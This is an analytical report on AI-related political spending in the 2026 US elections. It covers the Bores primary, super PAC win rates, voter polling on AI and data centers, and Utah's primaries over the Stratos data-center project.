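Bloomberg's money had no obvious connection to AI. Stand for New York PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists him as its only donor, with $10 million, and shows $7.5 million in independent expenditures by June 3. Nuestro PAC's motives are less clear. It says it represents Latino interests, but one of its donors had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026)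 suggested that this might be part of the AI fight.

Outside groups spent more on Bores's side than on the other, about $23 million to $18 million, if attacks on Lasher are counted as help for Bores. Until June, though, he had looked like an underdog whom the industry was heavily outspending.

### Did the attack help him?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the attack backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

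Polls from March, four months after the announcement, support only part of this. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* compared surveys from three camps. Leading the Future's poll and George Conway's both put Bores at 11 percent, while Public First's had him leading with 20. If the first two were right, months of publicity had barely lifted him out of single digits, and most of his rise came later.

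Lasher rose from 6 percent in Leading the Future's March poll to 39 percent in the primary, a gain of 33 points, while Bores gained 24. Measured from Public First's poll, the gains were smaller, 20 points for Lasher and 15 for Bores. Voters were leaving Schlossberg and Conway, and undecided voters were choosing candidates, which would probably have raised Bores's share even if AI companies had stayed out of the race.

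The backfire argument is stronger if it includes the money that came to Bores's defense. Suppose that none of the $19.9 million would have arrived without the attack. Let *f* be the number of votes Bores gained per million dollars of friendly ads, and *a* the number he lost per million dollars of attacks. The whole fight then hurt him only if

8.2 × *a* > 19.9 × *f*

which means that an attack dollar had to move more than about 2.4 times as many votes as a friendly one. That is possible. The attacks had five months to sink in, while most of the friendly money arrived in the last two weeks, when Wimbish reported that early voting had already started.

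Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, met voters who had turned against Bores because of what they had heard about Palantir and Anthropic. Others chose Bores within about thirty seconds of hearing that a major Trump donor was paying for the ads. These are one supporter's anecdotes, but they point to a weakness in the industry's method. Fairshake's ads work best when politicians know why the money was spent and voters don't. In New York, the network announced its reason in November, which gave its opponents seven months to tell voters. Green said the Guardrails Alliance wanted to turn the industry's spending "from an asset to a liability."

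Lasher might have won anyway. He had endorsements from Nadler and Hochul and millions of dollars in support from Bloomberg, and he was already well ahead in prediction markets in March. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, said AI was not a top priority for voters. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that it ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more ground than any other.

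### The cosponsor who won

Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a data-center moratorium. "We win either way," Carson said before the vote. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote afterward that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

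The campaign failed to keep a supporter of AI oversight out of this seat, but it may still have served as a warning. Think Big's filings show no spending against Lasher, who had cosponsored the same bill. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that, from Leading the Future's perspective, the message was that legislators who lead a push for regulation without the industry's input will become targets. Other state legislators could reasonably conclude that they would risk becoming targets by writing an AI bill but not by cosponsoring one.

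Cosponsors are easy to find for a popular bill, as the Green New Deal showed, but somebody has to draft the text, answer the companies' objections and negotiate with the governor. If a network can scare off the few members willing to do that work, it can seriously obstruct legislation without frightening anyone else.

Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act and accepted the weaker version that Hochul signed, yet it kept attacking Bores, who had also accepted the changes. Similarly, Senator Bill Cassidy got no credit from Trump for voting to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. This undermines the warning to other legislators, because those who expect the same treatment have less reason to weaken a bill once the attacks have begun, though perhaps more reason never to introduce it.

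### Did it frighten anyone else?

Shortly before the vote, Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said, "They want to send a message to any member of Congress." Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, expected the winning side to use its victory to threaten other candidates, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Smith also worried that a loss would lead people to believe that crossing the industry was dangerous, as Katie Porter's defeat had done for crypto.

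Leading the Future didn't take credit for Bores's defeat, whereas Fairshake built its reputation partly on Porter's, which it probably didn't cause. Leading the Future's election-night statement left out Bores's name and said the group supported "strong and smart guardrails." A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on this scale. Carson said his side had suffered a "tactical defeat" but won a "strategic victory," which Kovacevich dismissed as spin.

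No legislator seems to have publicly said that Bores's treatment led them to drop or weaken an AI bill. The RAISE Act itself did get weaker within weeks of the November announcement, but that decision was mostly Hochul's, and she had no primary opponent in 2026. The industry had opposed the bill since the legislature passed it, and California's law gave her an obvious model for a compromise. The threat may have added to the pressure on her, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

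Others said they would carry on. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, lead a national task force of state legislators on AI. In 2025, as tech companies stepped up their opposition, they promised in a joint statement to Pluribus News that their bipartisan work on AI standards would continue. Legislators willing to make such a statement are the least likely to be scared, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Fiefia won a state Senate primary on the night Bores lost, and said he would keep working on AI policy.

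Democrats in Washington haven't avoided Bores either. In September he launched a nonprofit called Who Decides, which had raised $10 million to help organizations that Democrats already trust develop their own positions on AI. He told Gioino that seven major presidential hopefuls had contacted him since the primary, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which drew Washington's attention to AI safety. All of them were Democrats. Bores was promoting a new organization and had good reason to mention these calls, and a phone call commits a politician to much less than sponsoring a bill does. But fewer of them would have called if his defeat had made him a political liability.

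OpenAI also changed its position, and by late June it supported stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Carson claimed that pressure from his super PACs had led the company to distance itself from Leading the Future. He may be partly right, but the White House had also become more interested in regulating those models, and Carson told CNBC that powerful new models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had led to more discussion of AI legislation in Congress.

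These signs can't rule out deterrence. The studies of Congress had the same problem, since a threat that works may leave no evidence. Someone who decides not to write an AI bill, or to avoid the subject until after a run for Congress, has no reason to announce it. A better test will be who introduces oversight bills in the 2027 state legislative sessions, especially whether they include members considering a run for an open congressional seat. Even then, the companies' models and the news about them will have changed so much since 2025 that one primary's effect will be hard to isolate.

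Those members will also want to know whether anyone would spend money to defend them. Jobs and Democracy PAC put 81 percent of its independent spending for the election cycle into this race and had $670,000 left at the end of September. Public First Action says it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Even if it had spent none of that, the money would pay for only about five efforts as expensive as the failed effort to elect Bores.

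## AI money in the other 2026 races

Leading the Future spent heavily to keep Alex Bores out of Congress, but in most other races it tried to help candidates win. So did Public First, the rival network that wants stricter AI rules. Reporters usually judge such groups by how many of their candidates won, which is weak evidence of whether other legislators fear them.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections through November 6, based on Transformer's count of federal filings. Groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Outside the Bores race, their totals were closer, at roughly $20 million and $24 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats, based on Molly White's tracker,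 which may count more groups. Super PACs were due to file fuller reports with the Federal Election Commission on December 3, which could change both totals.

The industry's side raised far more than it spent. By April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The $27.9 million in spending is about a fifth of that. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts to political groups from AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors.

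### Who won the primaries

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, helped three candidates win crowded Republican primaries in Texas in early March, when the first primaries were held. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising that supported one of them, Chris Gober.

Two weeks later, the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). Leading the Future spent heavily on two candidates there, and one won. Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman attempting a comeback, lost after the network spent $1.4 million on him. Melissa Bean, another former member, won an open seat with $1.1 million from the network and more from crypto and pro-Israel groups, according to Common Dreams.

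The table lists twelve primaries with available spending figures. Besides those two sources, the amounts come from Transformer, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) and an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Some of these amounts leave out late spending.

| Candidate | Backer | Spending | Served in Congress before? | Primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
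| Melissa Bean, Illinois 8th | Leading the Future | $1.1 million | Former member | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Illinois 2nd | Leading the Future | $1.4 million | Former member | Lost |
| Ritchie Torres, New York 15th | Leading the Future | $0.9 million | Incumbent | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $0.5 million | No | Won |
| Chris Gober, Texas 10th | Leading the Future | $0.7 million | No | Won |
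| Jessica Steinmann, Texas 8th | Leading the Future | $0.5 million | No | Won |
| Tom Sell, Texas 19th | Leading the Future | $0.6 million | No | Won runoff |
| Clay Fuller, Georgia 14th | Leading the Future | $0.7 million | No | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina 4th | Public First | $1.6 million | Incumbent | Won narrowly |
| Colin Allred, Texas 33rd | Public First | $0.4 million | Former member | Won runoff |
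| Alex Mealer, Texas 9th | Public First | $0.7 million | No | Won runoff |
| Carlos De La Cruz, Texas 35th | Public First | $1.5 million | No | Won runoff |

Eleven of the twelve won, and five had already served in Congress. Some of the newcomers had other advantages. Fox News reported that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to support three Republicans in primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. All three districts were reliably Republican, and Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates.

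Foushee's race is the one that AI money is most likely to have decided. She led her challenger by little more than 1,000 votes on primary night, after Public First had spent $1.6 million supporting her. The network helped an incumbent roughly as Sunrise helped Ed Markey, but with advertisements instead of volunteers.

Allred's race is the only one in the table in which an AI group helped defeat a sitting member of Congress in a primary. He beat Representative Julie Johnson 55 to 45 percent in the May runoff. Voters already knew him because he had represented a Dallas district before her and had run for the Senate, so the $400,000 that Public First spent was probably a small part of the reason he won. There is no sign that the network was punishing Johnson for a vote on AI.

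### How to read a win rate

Crypto and AI groups together spent $133.8 million on the primaries for 88 seats. They got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, according to White's *Election results*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a similar record for crypto super PACs in 2024, when 53 of the 58 candidates they spent on reached Congress.

The 2026 record is weaker when measured in dollars. Only 72 percent of the money backed the winning side, because the groups spent much of it on a few hard races. Public First is an extreme example. It won all four of its primaries in the table above but lost the Bores race, where it spent most of its money.

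Neither figure shows how much difference the money made. Suppose one group backs ten candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning without its help, and its ads have no effect. It should expect nine wins, none of which it caused. A second group backs ten underdogs with a 20 percent chance each and raises their chances to 50 percent. It should expect five wins, three of which it caused.

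A group may benefit from backing candidates even if its win rate is meaningless, because members who received early help may feel grateful, or at least return a call. American Mission also spent $260,000 on Jay Obernolte, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, shortly before he proposed his draft preemption bill in June. He had long worked on the subject, so the money is better understood as support for an ally than as the reason for the bill.

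If a group wants to frighten incumbents, wins by friendly candidates matter less than how often the group opposed incumbents and how those incumbents did compared with similar ones whom nobody attacked.

### The November results

Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them, Gage reports. All three of its candidates were Republicans:

- Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat. Leading the Future's groups spent $3.2 million for Graham in the federal record, or $4.8 million according to press reports.
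- Aaron Flint lost in Montana's 1st District, one of the three that Fox News had called reliably Republican.
- Laurie Buckhout, who had won her primary with the network's help, lost in North Carolina's 1st District.

The network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and most of its winners came from those.

The Democrats Public First backed won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Among the Republicans it backed, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Mealer and De La Cruz lost in Texas, and Rhett Marques lost in Alabama. In Florida, Scott Singer, the candidate backed by advocates of stronger rules, lost to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom the industry supported through Leading the Future.

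Another group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republican candidates for the Senate in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost. In Maine it spent $810,000 supporting Susan Collins, who had cosponsored the 2025 amendment that removed the ban on state AI laws. Evidently, this pro-industry group was still willing to back her when control of the Senate was at stake. A legislator who heard only about the Bores campaign would overestimate how consistently the industry punishes its opponents.

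These results cover 16 candidates: the three Leading the Future backed who lost, the nine Public First backed, Moskowitz, and the three Senate Republicans. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 15 of the 16. Predicting that every candidate backed by the stricter side would win and every candidate backed by the industry would lose would have been right for 11. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and a wave of that size hides any effect the AI money had.

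Scott Wiener, Public First's fourth winning Democrat, wrote SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, and will now represent San Francisco in Congress. The seat is safely Democratic, so his victory is weak evidence about general elections. But state legislators wondering whether an AI bill will end their chances of higher office can weigh his example against that of Bores.

### Punishing candidates who take AI money

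Two super PACs targeted candidates because the AI industry backed them. The Guardrails Alliance, which unions and progressive groups had set up during the Bores race, announced in October that it would spend $1.2 million against such candidates. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, named its targets as Flint, the Arizona Republican Jay Feely and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. The group later added Buckhout and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Tomorrow Together, run by Karthik Ganapathy and by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, opposed Husted, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas and four House Republicans.

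Every target lost. Gage calls this a record of 11 for 11, but Husted was on both lists, so the groups defeated ten people at most. Nine were Republicans. If each Republican had an even chance of losing, all nine would lose about once in 500 tries. In a wave year the chance for a Republican in a close race may have been more like 85 percent, and

0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23

so there was nearly one chance in four that all nine would lose even if the ads had no effect. The real figure is probably higher, because a wave affects all close races together. Gage also warns that the money and the wave are hard to separate.

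Gomez's defeat is the most interesting of the ten for studying primary threats. Under California's top-two system, he faced a fellow Democrat, the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres, so the national swing against Republicans can't explain why he lost. The race resembles a successful primary challenge because an incumbent with AI industry support lost to a rival from his party's left while a group attacked him for that support.

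But Gomez was already vulnerable, having beaten another Democrat by only about two points in 2022. Gonzales-Torres also ran on the rest of the left's program, and the Guardrails Alliance had divided a modest sum among several races. This one case has too many other explanations to establish that taking AI money causes incumbents to lose their seats.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were AI boosters, based on its ratings of every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). To show that boosting AI hurt them, Newsweek would need to compare this with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also around 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. Newsweek also made its count before many of the Republican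 losses were known.

### How much voters cared about AI

Polls taken around the election seem to contradict each other. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country (*It was a data center election after all*, Reason, 2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last on its list, with 1 percent of respondents saying it had driven their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But in NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI was a crucial or major factor.

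Much of the gap comes from how the pollsters asked:

| Poll | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Name the most important issue | 3 percent |
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1 percent |
| NBC exit poll | Rate how much one issue mattered | 56 percent crucial or major |

A voter who cares most about prices can also rate several other issues as major factors, but can choose only one issue as the most important. The exit poll therefore measures how many people were thinking about AI, while the other two come closer to measuring how many might change their vote because of it. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reported that the economy concerned voters most.

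The exit poll also combines different concerns. Gage describes its subject as "AI and data centers," while Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it as AI data centers. Either way, a voter worried about electric bills would give the same answer as one worried about an AI system helping to make a virus. The 56 percent combines "crucial" with "major," and could have included voters who wanted more data centers. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, Cygnal's voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, but that doesn't show whether they wanted safety audits or cheaper electricity.

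Advocates have picked the numbers that suit them. Climate Power, an environmental group, publicized a Hart Research poll giving Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Democrats led on almost every issue that night, so this lead is unsurprising. Reason argues that data centers mattered a great deal, but reports that Democrats who emphasized them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to attack. Candidates in harder races may also have been more likely to campaign on the issue.

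For a legislator deciding how to vote, even the small numbers can be worth something. Suppose that 3 percent of primary voters decided on AI alone and supported an oversight bill by 70 to 30. Voting yes would add

3 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 1.2 points

to the legislator's margin, and voting no would subtract the same amount, a difference of 2.4 points. With Cygnal's 1 percent, the difference is 0.8 points. That would decide a very close primary, such as the one Phil Berger lost by 23 votes, but few others. Activists would have to raise the number of people who vote on the issue before incumbents had much to fear from them, and none of these polls looked at primary voters separately.

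### The industry lowers its profile

Hostility to AI seems to have changed how the industry spent its money. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into Bores's primary. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data center construction.

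Leading the Future could have spent much more. It had $34 million on hand in late October, after spending $7.4 million on the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis. It finished with just over $20 million and said it was looking toward 2028. Unspent money can still worry legislators, as Fairshake's reserves did, so the group may have limited its autumn spending partly to save money.

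But some of its backers had lost confidence. Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation around the end of September after pressure from tech workers, Curi reported. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Employees and public opinion put this pressure on the donors without defeating any legislator.

The network had also grown more careful about its advertisements. Think Big's early attack on Bores discussed AI policy, but American Mission's ads in Texas barely mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune found, however, that many candidates backed by AI super PACs expressed support for the technology on their campaign websites. Since super PACs can't coordinate with candidates, a public web page is one of the few ways a candidate can let them know that help would be welcome.

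The Guardrails Alliance wants candidates to do the reverse and reject the money. So far few seem to have publicly refused it. Micah Lasher promised not to take his cues from the AI companies, but only after he had won. A candidate can return a direct donation from an AI executive but can't stop a super PAC from buying supportive ads, so refusing would mean denouncing ads that might decide the race. Few candidates in a close primary will do that until they think attacks over AI money would lose them more votes than the ads would win.

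### Lawmakers since the vote

Lori Trahan's call for "floor preemption" is the clearest new position on AI oversight that a member of Congress has taken since the election. Her party's new majority is a simpler explanation for it than super PAC spending. No lawmaker seems to have said publicly that AI money, or opposition to it, changed their mind.

The states may act sooner. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who had taken a hard line against data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Governors can veto oversight bills or bargain over them, as New York's did, but these three made their promises about data centers, so an activist who wants incident reports or audits from AI developers would have to win that commitment separately.

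## Utah and the primaries fought over data centers

On June 23, 2026, Republican primary voters in Utah voted out the president of the state Senate, Stuart Adams, and two county commissioners. All three had helped a huge data center move forward. Voters also replaced another senator, Dan McCay, with Doug Fiefia, a state representative whose AI safety bill the White House had opposed. These primaries are the closest example of incumbents losing in a fight over AI, but the fight in Adams's race was about land, water and electricity, and AI probably didn't decide McCay's.

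### The Stratos project

Kevin O'Leary, the *Shark Tank* investor, wants to build a data-center campus called Stratos in Box Elder County, near the northern end of the Great Salt Lake. The original plan covered 40,000 acres, almost three times the area of Manhattan, and allowed power plants with up to 9 gigawatts of capacity. Utah had just had its driest winter on record.

Adams chaired the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state agency that can bypass local land-use rules inside its project areas. According to KUER's *Stratos backlash leaves Gov. Cox, lawmakers open to more data center oversight* (2026), MIDA first approved Stratos in April. The Box Elder commissioners consented in early May while hundreds of people protested at their meeting. The county then rejected opponents' application for a referendum on the decision, so the June primary was the next chance to vote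 on anyone responsible.

Adams's district is in Davis and Morgan counties, not Box Elder, but the anger had spread across the state. A poll cited in KSL's *Utah Senate president calls for drastic reduction* found 53 percent of Utahns against the project and 30 percent for it.

Adams had never faced a primary in his 16 years in the Senate. In 2026 Braden Hess and Stephanie Hollist, a former lawyer for Weber State University, challenged him. Hollist had entered the race well before the project became controversial and raised about $190,000, so he would have had a contest anyway. Taylor Morgan, a political consultant, had thought Adams was vulnerable but would win narrowly, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Unpacking Utah's primary upsets* (2026). But the political scientist Damon Cann said in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* that the race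 would almost certainly have been uncompetitive without the project.

Mason Hughes, whose firm worked for Hollist, says in the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) that voters used to ask her canvassers what kind of Republican she was. After the news about MIDA, they most often asked, "Is Stephanie corrupt?" The newspaper had reported that Adams and political committees he controlled took donations from companies with business before MIDA. Adams said that no donation had any connection to the data center.

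### Adams asks for cuts

On June 1, three weeks before the vote, Adams published a letter to O'Leary. The Utah Senate's *President Adams Calls for 75% Reduction in Proposed Data Center Project Area* (2026) lists his conditions. He wanted the site cut from 40,000 acres to about 10,000, the most water-efficient technology available, excess water sent to the Great Salt Lake, protection for wildlife and farmland, independent scientific reviews, and a public website showing every permit.

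This is how a primary threat is meant to work. An official who had moved a project forward pressed its developer for concessions while voters could still punish him. The letter had no legal force, and O'Leary at first said he wouldn't back down, but three days later he partly did.

Adams's office announced that O'Leary had accepted every condition. But Cabrera (2026) reported in *O'Leary agrees to cut Stratos data center area in half* that the site would shrink to 20,000 acres, twice the acreage Adams had asked for. O'Leary promised to leave most of the remaining land as open space, which let both men describe the result as a 75 percent reduction. Even Adams said the promises still had to become written commitments.

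O'Leary told NBC News about Adams's shift, "I know he did it for political reasons," according to the Miami Herald. Adams told the Deseret News (2026) that he would have stayed involved regardless of the election. The timing favors O'Leary's explanation, but Governor Spencer Cox also shifted, though he was not on the ballot. In May he criticized the project's opponents and said the state had an "obligation" to let it go ahead. By the end of the month he had signed an executive order setting guidelines for large data centers, according to KSL's *Cox signs new order for data center development after public outcry*. Public anger was therefore enough to move one official who faced no primary, so some of Adams's shift might have happened without challengers.

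### Too late to help

The *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026) gives the final count:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stephanie Hollist | 7,726 | 43.1 percent |
| Stuart Adams | 6,113 | 34.1 percent |
| Braden Hess | 4,074 | 22.7 percent |

Adams might have done better against a single challenger, since Morgan thought Hess had taken conservative votes from Adams. But if Hess's voters had all voted for one of the other two candidates, Adams would have needed 2,844 of them, or 70 percent, to win. According to KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers*, no sitting Senate president or House speaker in modern Utah had lost a primary before.

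Matthew Burbank, a political scientist at the University of Utah, told KSL that Adams's change of position came too late. Adams had already helped approve the project by June, and a letter could not undo that, so switching probably did little to lower his risk of defeat. A group that wants concessions has to make its threat before the decision, when the official still has something to gain by listening. Other legislators can still learn from Adams's defeat, but it came too late to affect the first approval of Stratos.

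Adams had also faced criticism in 2025 over reports that he prompted a change in the law that helped a relative in a criminal case. Leah Murray, who directs a politics institute at Weber State, thought voters had been annoyed with legislative leaders for some time and that Adams was the one they could reach. Her view fits the corruption question Hollist's canvassers kept hearing, and Stratos gave voters a specific reason to act on a suspicion they already had.

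The Box Elder commissioners' races are a clearer test because voters were judging local officials on a local project. Two weeks before the vote, Boyd Bingham and Lee Perry passed a 180-day data-center moratorium that exempted Stratos, but both still lost. Perry said his race came down to that project, which he thought state leaders had forced on the county. Even in the county where the opposition had organized, Bingham won about 48 percent of the Republican vote and Perry about 46 percent.

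### Blake Moore keeps his seat

Representative Blake Moore, a member of the House Republican leadership, faced state legislator Karianne Lisonbee in a primary on the same day. Lisonbee tried to make his position on Stratos a central issue, according to Axios. Moore never directly opposed the project. He argued that data centers mattered for national security and that local people should have a say over water and other resources. He won by 56.7 to 43.3 percent.

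The issue probably helped Lisonbee in Box Elder County. The canvass shows she carried the county by 4,674 votes to 4,615, or 50.3 percent, but got 42.6 percent in the rest of the district. The gap of nearly eight points is an upper estimate of what anger over Stratos added there, because counties differ in other ways. Lisonbee also attacked Moore over redistricting and over living outside the district, so some of her support had nothing to do with data centers.

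Unlike Adams and the commissioners, Moore had no vote on Stratos. Voters seem to have punished the officials who approved the project more readily than one who only declined to condemn it. If so, the same anger will be harder to use against members of Congress, most of whom have never approved a data center.

Liban Mohamed, a tech policy advocate, campaigned for a crackdown on data centers in the Democratic primary for Utah's 1st District. He lost to Ben McAdams, a former congressman whom Leading the Future supported. Sid Miller, the incumbent Texas agriculture commissioner, also took the popular side by campaigning against data centers, and he lost his Republican primary.

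### Did AI decide Fiefia's race?

Fiefia, who used to manage a sales team at Google, wrote House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans, set civil penalties, and protected employees who reported dangers. A House committee passed it unanimously.

On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the Utah House then set the bill aside on a motion by its majority leader, Casey Snider, and never took a final vote on it.

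McCay was glad the bill died. It "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business," he said in AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026). Fiefia made regulating AI a centerpiece of his campaign and won by 7,038 votes to 3,088 (69.5 to 30.5 percent). An advocate of AI safety laws could easily read this as Republican voters punishing an incumbent for opposing such a law.

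The order of events makes that unlikely. According to KSL's *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*, McCay learned in late 2025 that Fiefia would run, before the White House intervened or the legislature considered the bill. By the April party convention, Fiefia had nearly 59 percent of the delegates, almost enough to end the contest there.

The margin is a second reason for doubt. For McCay to have won, 1,976 of Fiefia's voters, about one in five of everyone who voted, would have had to choose him instead. The issue of AI alone would have had to sway that many voters, but only 1 to 3 percent of voters named it as their main concern in the national polls around November.

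People who followed the race had other explanations. McCay blamed prices and his sponsorship of a bill that gave downtown Salt Lake City about $1 billion in subsidies for professional hockey but did little for his own district. Others pointed to his part in changing the state flag. Fiefia already represented some of the district's voters in the House, and Morgan said Fiefia worked harder than any state Senate candidate in years.

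AI may have helped Fiefia indirectly, because the White House memo brought him national attention that first-term legislators rarely get. He told the Salt Lake Tribune that the issues he heard about most were affordability, growth and protecting children online, so the part of his AI work that reached voters was mostly about children. His bill also covered catastrophic risks to the public, but this result doesn't show whether his voters cared about those.

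The race is better evidence that a Republican can openly defy the White House on an AI safety bill and still win a primary. The candidate won by 39 points, and no report of the race describes Trump campaigning against him. The White House may have had no reason to intervene, because it had already stopped the bill. Trump could treat a Republican whose bill became law more like he treated Indiana's senators.

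### Data centers on the ballot elsewhere

Other primaries were usually about which new candidate would win an open seat or take on the other party. *Data center foes win big in Tuesday's primaries* (Cama and Crampton, 2026) describes the August votes in Michigan and Kansas, and Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* covers Wisconsin and Wyoming.

| Primary | Critic of data centers | What the critic wanted | Result |
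|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, US Senate, Democratic | Abdul El-Sayed | Moratoria until Congress sets protections | Won |
| Michigan 7th, US House, Democratic | William Lawrence | Federal moratorium | Won |
| Kansas governor, Democratic | Cindy Holscher | Statewide moratorium | Won |
| Kansas governor, Republican | Rivals of Ty Masterson | No tax incentives | Lost |
| Wisconsin governor, Democratic | Francesca Hong | Statewide moratorium | Lost |
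| Wyoming, US House, Republican | Chuck Gray | Federal ban | Won |

None of these primaries removed the seat's incumbent. The winners also campaigned on many other issues. Lawrence co-founded the Sunrise Movement, and El-Sayed was the more progressive candidate in a party whose voters were turning against moderates that year.

Hong's race shows how quickly the advantage can disappear. In July she led by 22 points in a respected poll, according to Semafor, and was the only candidate who supported a moratorium. Her four rivals responded by promising to end tax incentives for data centers and to require union labor. The field then narrowed, the governor backed Milwaukee County Executive David Crowley, and Crowley won. Even so, Hong had pushed her rivals part of the way toward her position, so challengers can change policy without winning if their opponents are free to copy them.

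Voters had more direct ways to act at the local level. In Festus, Missouri, they removed city council members after the council approved a data center. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centers on November ballots in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. According to Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Data-center opponents got results faster than AI safety campaigners partly because these measures settle the question without anyone having to pressure a legislator, while no county can hold a vote on how a company tests its models.

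Officials also responded to pressure from the general election. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had called his state the epicenter of AI development. After his Democratic opponent attacked him over data centers, he proposed restricting them in rural areas and ending their tax breaks, but he lost to her. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, imposed new rules after a Republican challenger attacked him on the issue. Voters in both parties lean the same way on data centers, so an incumbent has to worry about both the primary and the general election.

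### What officials changed in Utah

After Adams's defeat, Utah's politicians mostly agreed that MIDA had too much power. Cox said in August that he would push for "major reform" of the agency. The legislature had rejected his earlier proposals to change it, according to FOX 13's *Cox pushes MIDA reforms after data center blowup*. Cox also said he was open to requiring every new data center to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water. House Speaker Mike Schultz said in November that MIDA shouldn't decide on new data centers.

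These are promises so far, and the legislature doesn't meet until January. The clearest change in law came on December 2, when Box Elder County commissioners banned data centers in unincorporated areas unless they need less than 10 megawatts of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. Bingham and Perry had a month left in office. Perry told KSL that he wished the county had passed such a law years earlier (*After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*).

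Stratos is exempt from the ban, although it would use about 100 times that much water. O'Leary's company is still pursuing the project. It has filed for water rights and limited the first phase of power generation to 1.5 gigawatts, while opponents pursue three lawsuits, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. The campaign that removed three officials has so far won a smaller site, a slower start and rules that apply to other projects but not to Stratos.

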